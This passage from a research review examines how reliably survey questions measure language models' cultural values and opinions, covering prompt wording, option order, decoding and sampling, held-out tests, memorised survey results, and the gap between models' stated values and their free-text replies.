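The researchers recommend leaving out questions on which the ratio exceeds 1. That works for single questions, but a map position requires all ten answers, and only Qwen2.5-3B would keep its position under this rule. Llama-3.1-8B has no position even without this rule, because it refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can raise the ratio. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, the median ratio was 1.45, compared with 0.95 for the survey's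 own wording.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the noise from question format with the differences between countries, which is more useful for judging whose opinions a model shares. They put 180 four-point questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options and asked for either an option's number or its full text. These changes often shifted the average answer by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

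Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from each country. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from a country's answers as two countries' answers were from each other. After software optimised the prompt using half of the questions, the ratio was still 1.94, so another country's real answers would have been a better substitute than the model's. But part of this gap probably comes from comparing the models' single answers with national averages. On a four-point scale, a single answer can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Two countries that average 0.48 and 0.52 are 0.04 apart, but the closest possible answer to either is about 0.15 away.

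The answer options can also affect whether a model expresses an opinion at all. In another test, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others when it had no neutral option, as an earlier study had found, but chose "No preference" every time when that option was available. The model may have a weak leaning that appears only when it has to choose, or the question may have produced the leaning. The same doubt applies to four-point survey questions, which also lack a neutral option.

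### How the model produces its answer

How researchers get an answer from a model matters as much as the prompt. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) put 143 WVS questions to four small open models in English, German and Czech. Some prompts asked only for a number, and others asked for reasons first. The study also compared greedy decoding with the average of many sampled answers. The table shows the mean squared difference between one Mistral model's answers and Americans' average answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

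| Prompt | Greedy decoding | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Reasons first | 0.188 | 0.022 |

For comparison, the figure is 0.009 between Americans and Britons and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians. Depending on the settings, the same model looks fairly close to Americans or nearly three times as far from them as Germans are from Iranians.

Sampling helps partly because averaging can cancel out errors in individual answers. Suppose people average 0.5 on a question scored from 0 to 1, and a model answers 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The model's average is exactly right, although each of its answers is as far from 0.5 as possible. Libovický found that this measure takes about 100 samples to settle. Ten of the 25 earlier studies listed in the paper took only one answer to each prompt.

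Libovický also tested whether a model's answers correlate with each other as people's do. The model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, much as Williams and colleagues had suggested, and each conversation counted as one respondent. The study then calculated the correlation between each pair of questions across conversations and compared these correlations with those among real respondents. The difference between the correlations for two countries' respondents ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, while the difference between models and people was about 1.1 to 2.1. For Mistral, it was 1.62 under the settings that best matched American averages, and its answers were much more strongly correlated with each other than people's were.

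That result is a reason to distrust averages, but it doesn't yet test simulated populations. The conversations had no profiles and differed only by chance, so there was little reason to expect their answers to vary as people's do. A fairer test would give each conversation a different respondent's profile.

Comparisons between models may be safer than comparisons with countries. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models short scenarios with two defensible choices, one on each side of an Inglehart-Welzel axis. Changing the topic or the model's role moved scores by more than a fifth of the scale, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. A researcher could therefore say with some confidence that one model is more secular than another, but placing a model near Finland on the cultural map is harder because that depends on the score itself.

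A sound test keeps the survey's wording, shows the options in both orders, and uses several prompts with many samples of each. It reports the range of results as well as the average. Extra samples can't replace extra prompts, because they only measure the answer to one prompt more precisely. In an analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite, increasing the repeats from 1 to 20 raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the design in advance so that researchers can't pick the most striking version afterwards.

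### When the survey supplies both the profile and the answers

A model that answers consistently may still be copying the answer from its profile or its training data. Researchers can guard against this by withholding some information from the model, and what a good score shows depends on what they withhold.

| Held back | What a good score suggests | What may still inflate the score |
|---|---|---|
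| Questions | The model can infer views that the profile leaves out | Close relatives of the test questions in the profile |
| Respondents | It has learned patterns that apply to other people | Other people's answers to the same questions in training |
| Countries | It can estimate opinion where it has no data | Similar neighbouring countries in training |
| A whole survey | Its success doesn't depend on one questionnaire | Questions that appear in both surveys |

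Most developers of value profiles have tested them by holding back questions, respondents or countries. Holding back a whole survey is a harder test. Cao and colleagues used it when they trained on the WVS and tested on Pew questions, and *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) applies it to value profiles. The researchers built the profiles from SHARE, a European survey of older people, after removing questions that overlapped in meaning with the test questions. They then tested the profiles on questions from the Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey. Because two surveys rarely interview the same people, such a test can usually check only the answers of groups, not individuals.

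Held-back data also stop providing a fair test if the developer keeps checking the test score while adjusting the prompt. If 20 equally good prompts have scores that differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will on average be about 1.9 points above the prompts' true level. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of methods, therefore recommends separate data for training, for developing prompts and for the final test.

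*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* tests a method for simulating survey respondents with language models. The researchers chose the method's settings using one survey and one model, then applied them almost unchanged to two other surveys and to other models. The method usually matched or beat its rivals, but with GPT-6.1-Sol it did worse than a plain instruction to give diverse answers in one of two comparisons.

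A score on held-back data also needs a baseline. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compares language models with conventional statistical models trained on survey data, a comparison most studies of simulated respondents leave out. Even a separate survey shares some of the first one's gaps, so if both miss people who refuse interviews, a model can match both and still misrepresent the country.

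### Results the model may have seen in training

Leaving the answers out of the prompt doesn't help if they were already in the model's training data. The WVS restricts copying of its microdata, but national percentages appear in articles, charts and public datasets such as GlobalOpinionQA.

If a developer only wants to know how many Germans call religion important, it doesn't matter if the model has memorized the figure. But an estimate for Sudan has to be made without a published figure, and a test on Germany may overstate how well the model can do that. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) raises the same concern about simulated experiments and notes that researchers rarely check whether their test material overlaps with the training data.

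The cleanest way to keep a model from relying on memorized answers is to test it on answers published after its training data ends. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) tested GPT-4, whose training data ran to April 2023, on a wave of an American household survey released in October 2024. Researchers can also check whether accuracy drops at the cutoff. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares models' answers with annual surveys of computer security staff from 2017 to 2025. A drop would suggest that the model had relied on memory, although it could also mean that practice in the field had changed.

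Researchers don't always find a drop. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o predicted the results of papers from 2024 more accurately than papers from any earlier year, although its training data ended in October 2023. This is some evidence against memorisation. But social scientists often circulate drafts long before publication, so the model may have seen some of the results.

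Wave 7 of the WVS is old enough that current models may have memorised its answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* limits its American data to surveys since 2016, which it describes as only a partial remedy. The Indian answers are an exception for older models. The WVS added them in April 2024, about six months after GPT-4o's training data ended, so that model can't have memorised them. For newer models, developers could record predictions for wave 8 now and check them when each country's results come out.

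A model can score well on new survey results by repeating old ones, because many values change slowly. If 50 percent of a country's respondents called religion very important in wave 7 and 48 percent do in wave 8, a model that repeats the old figure will be only two points off. Researchers should therefore compare the model with a baseline that copies the previous wave, and check whether the model predicts the changes.

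Simulated answers may make this problem worse. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) warns that later models may train on these answers if people publish them as equivalent to human data. The supposedly human answers used for comparison could then include answers from earlier models.

### Whether a ticked option predicts free text

People ask chatbots for things like advice or help with a letter, and rarely ask them to choose between "very important" and "rather important". Tao and colleagues note that people's answers to values surveys correlate with their behaviour, but warn against assuming the same of language models.

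Later evidence supports the warning. Didenko and colleagues cite a study that compared the values in models' questionnaire answers with those in their free-text responses to situations. The median correlation within a model was 0.04. In another study they cite, models' stated values correlated at less than 0.3 with their behaviour in a donation task. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) also reviews several studies in which models' stated values differ from their choices.

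In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) used ordinary text to compare models with the WVS. They asked six models from Google and OpenAI to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and write what those people would say. The prompts were in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese and didn't name a country. GPT-3.5 then labelled each imaginary reply as for or against. For each topic, the researchers compared the share of replies in favour with the share in the joint EVS and WVS data.

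The correlation across topics was about 0.4 at best. Most pairs of countries correlate at 0.7 to 0.95, so people in another country would generally be a better guide than the model. Five of the six models were closer to American opinion than to local opinion when tested in Dutch, as were three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Google models with better language skills matched opinion more closely in all four languages, but for OpenAI models this was true only in English.

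Part of the poor match comes from inconsistency in the models' answers, which varied more between repeated prompts than the survey figures did between repeated samples of respondents. This limits how high the correlation can be. If a model's results correlate at 0.4 from one run to the next and the survey's correlate at 0.8 from one sample to the next, the highest correlation to expect between the model and the survey is about √(0.4 × 0.8), or 0.57. The task also only partly resembles normal use, because inventing ten survey replies is more like estimating a percentage than giving someone advice.

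### Asking people which replies they prefer

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for writing help or travel tips, and picked a favourite from four possible replies to each. For most requests, three of the replies differed along one of the Inglehart-Welzel axes, and the fourth was an ordinary reply from a Llama model. For someone struggling with a loss, for example, one reply might offer religious comfort and another might say that healing takes time.

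The researchers scored a choice as 1 if it was secular or self-expressive, 0.5 if balanced, and 0 if traditional or survival-oriented. They left out choices of the Llama reply and averaged the rest for each person. They then had 21 models answer the same requests freely, and GPT-4o judged where each reply fell relative to the balanced one. Its judgments matched the researchers' own labels 80 to 91 percent of the time.

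People in every country varied widely around the balanced position. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41 percent of people scored at least as high on both axes as the lowest-scoring models. Chance can't explain why the models were all on the same side, but it does explain some of the variation among people, because each person saw only about seven requests per axis. Someone who picked at random among the three replies would typically end up about 0.15 from the middle.

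The models could write other kinds of replies when asked. When the researchers sampled four replies separately from one model, at least one was traditional in only 15 percent of cases on average. When they instead asked for four replies that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60 percent. They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons between replies.

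This gives developers a different anchor from the WVS. Although the axes come from the same research, the judgments are from different people doing a different task, so a model can't score well by recalling published survey percentages. It also tests the kind of replies users read. But it covers only five countries, and in the main study the researchers decided which replies people could choose from.

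The replies people prefer can also differ from what they believe. A devout Brazilian may want travel tips that don't mention religion, and an atheist may like a religious message of condolence. A developer who simulates Brazilians needs to know what they believe, while a developer who builds an assistant for them needs to know which replies they want. Having the same people answer the survey and choose the replies they prefer would show how well their survey answers predict those choices.
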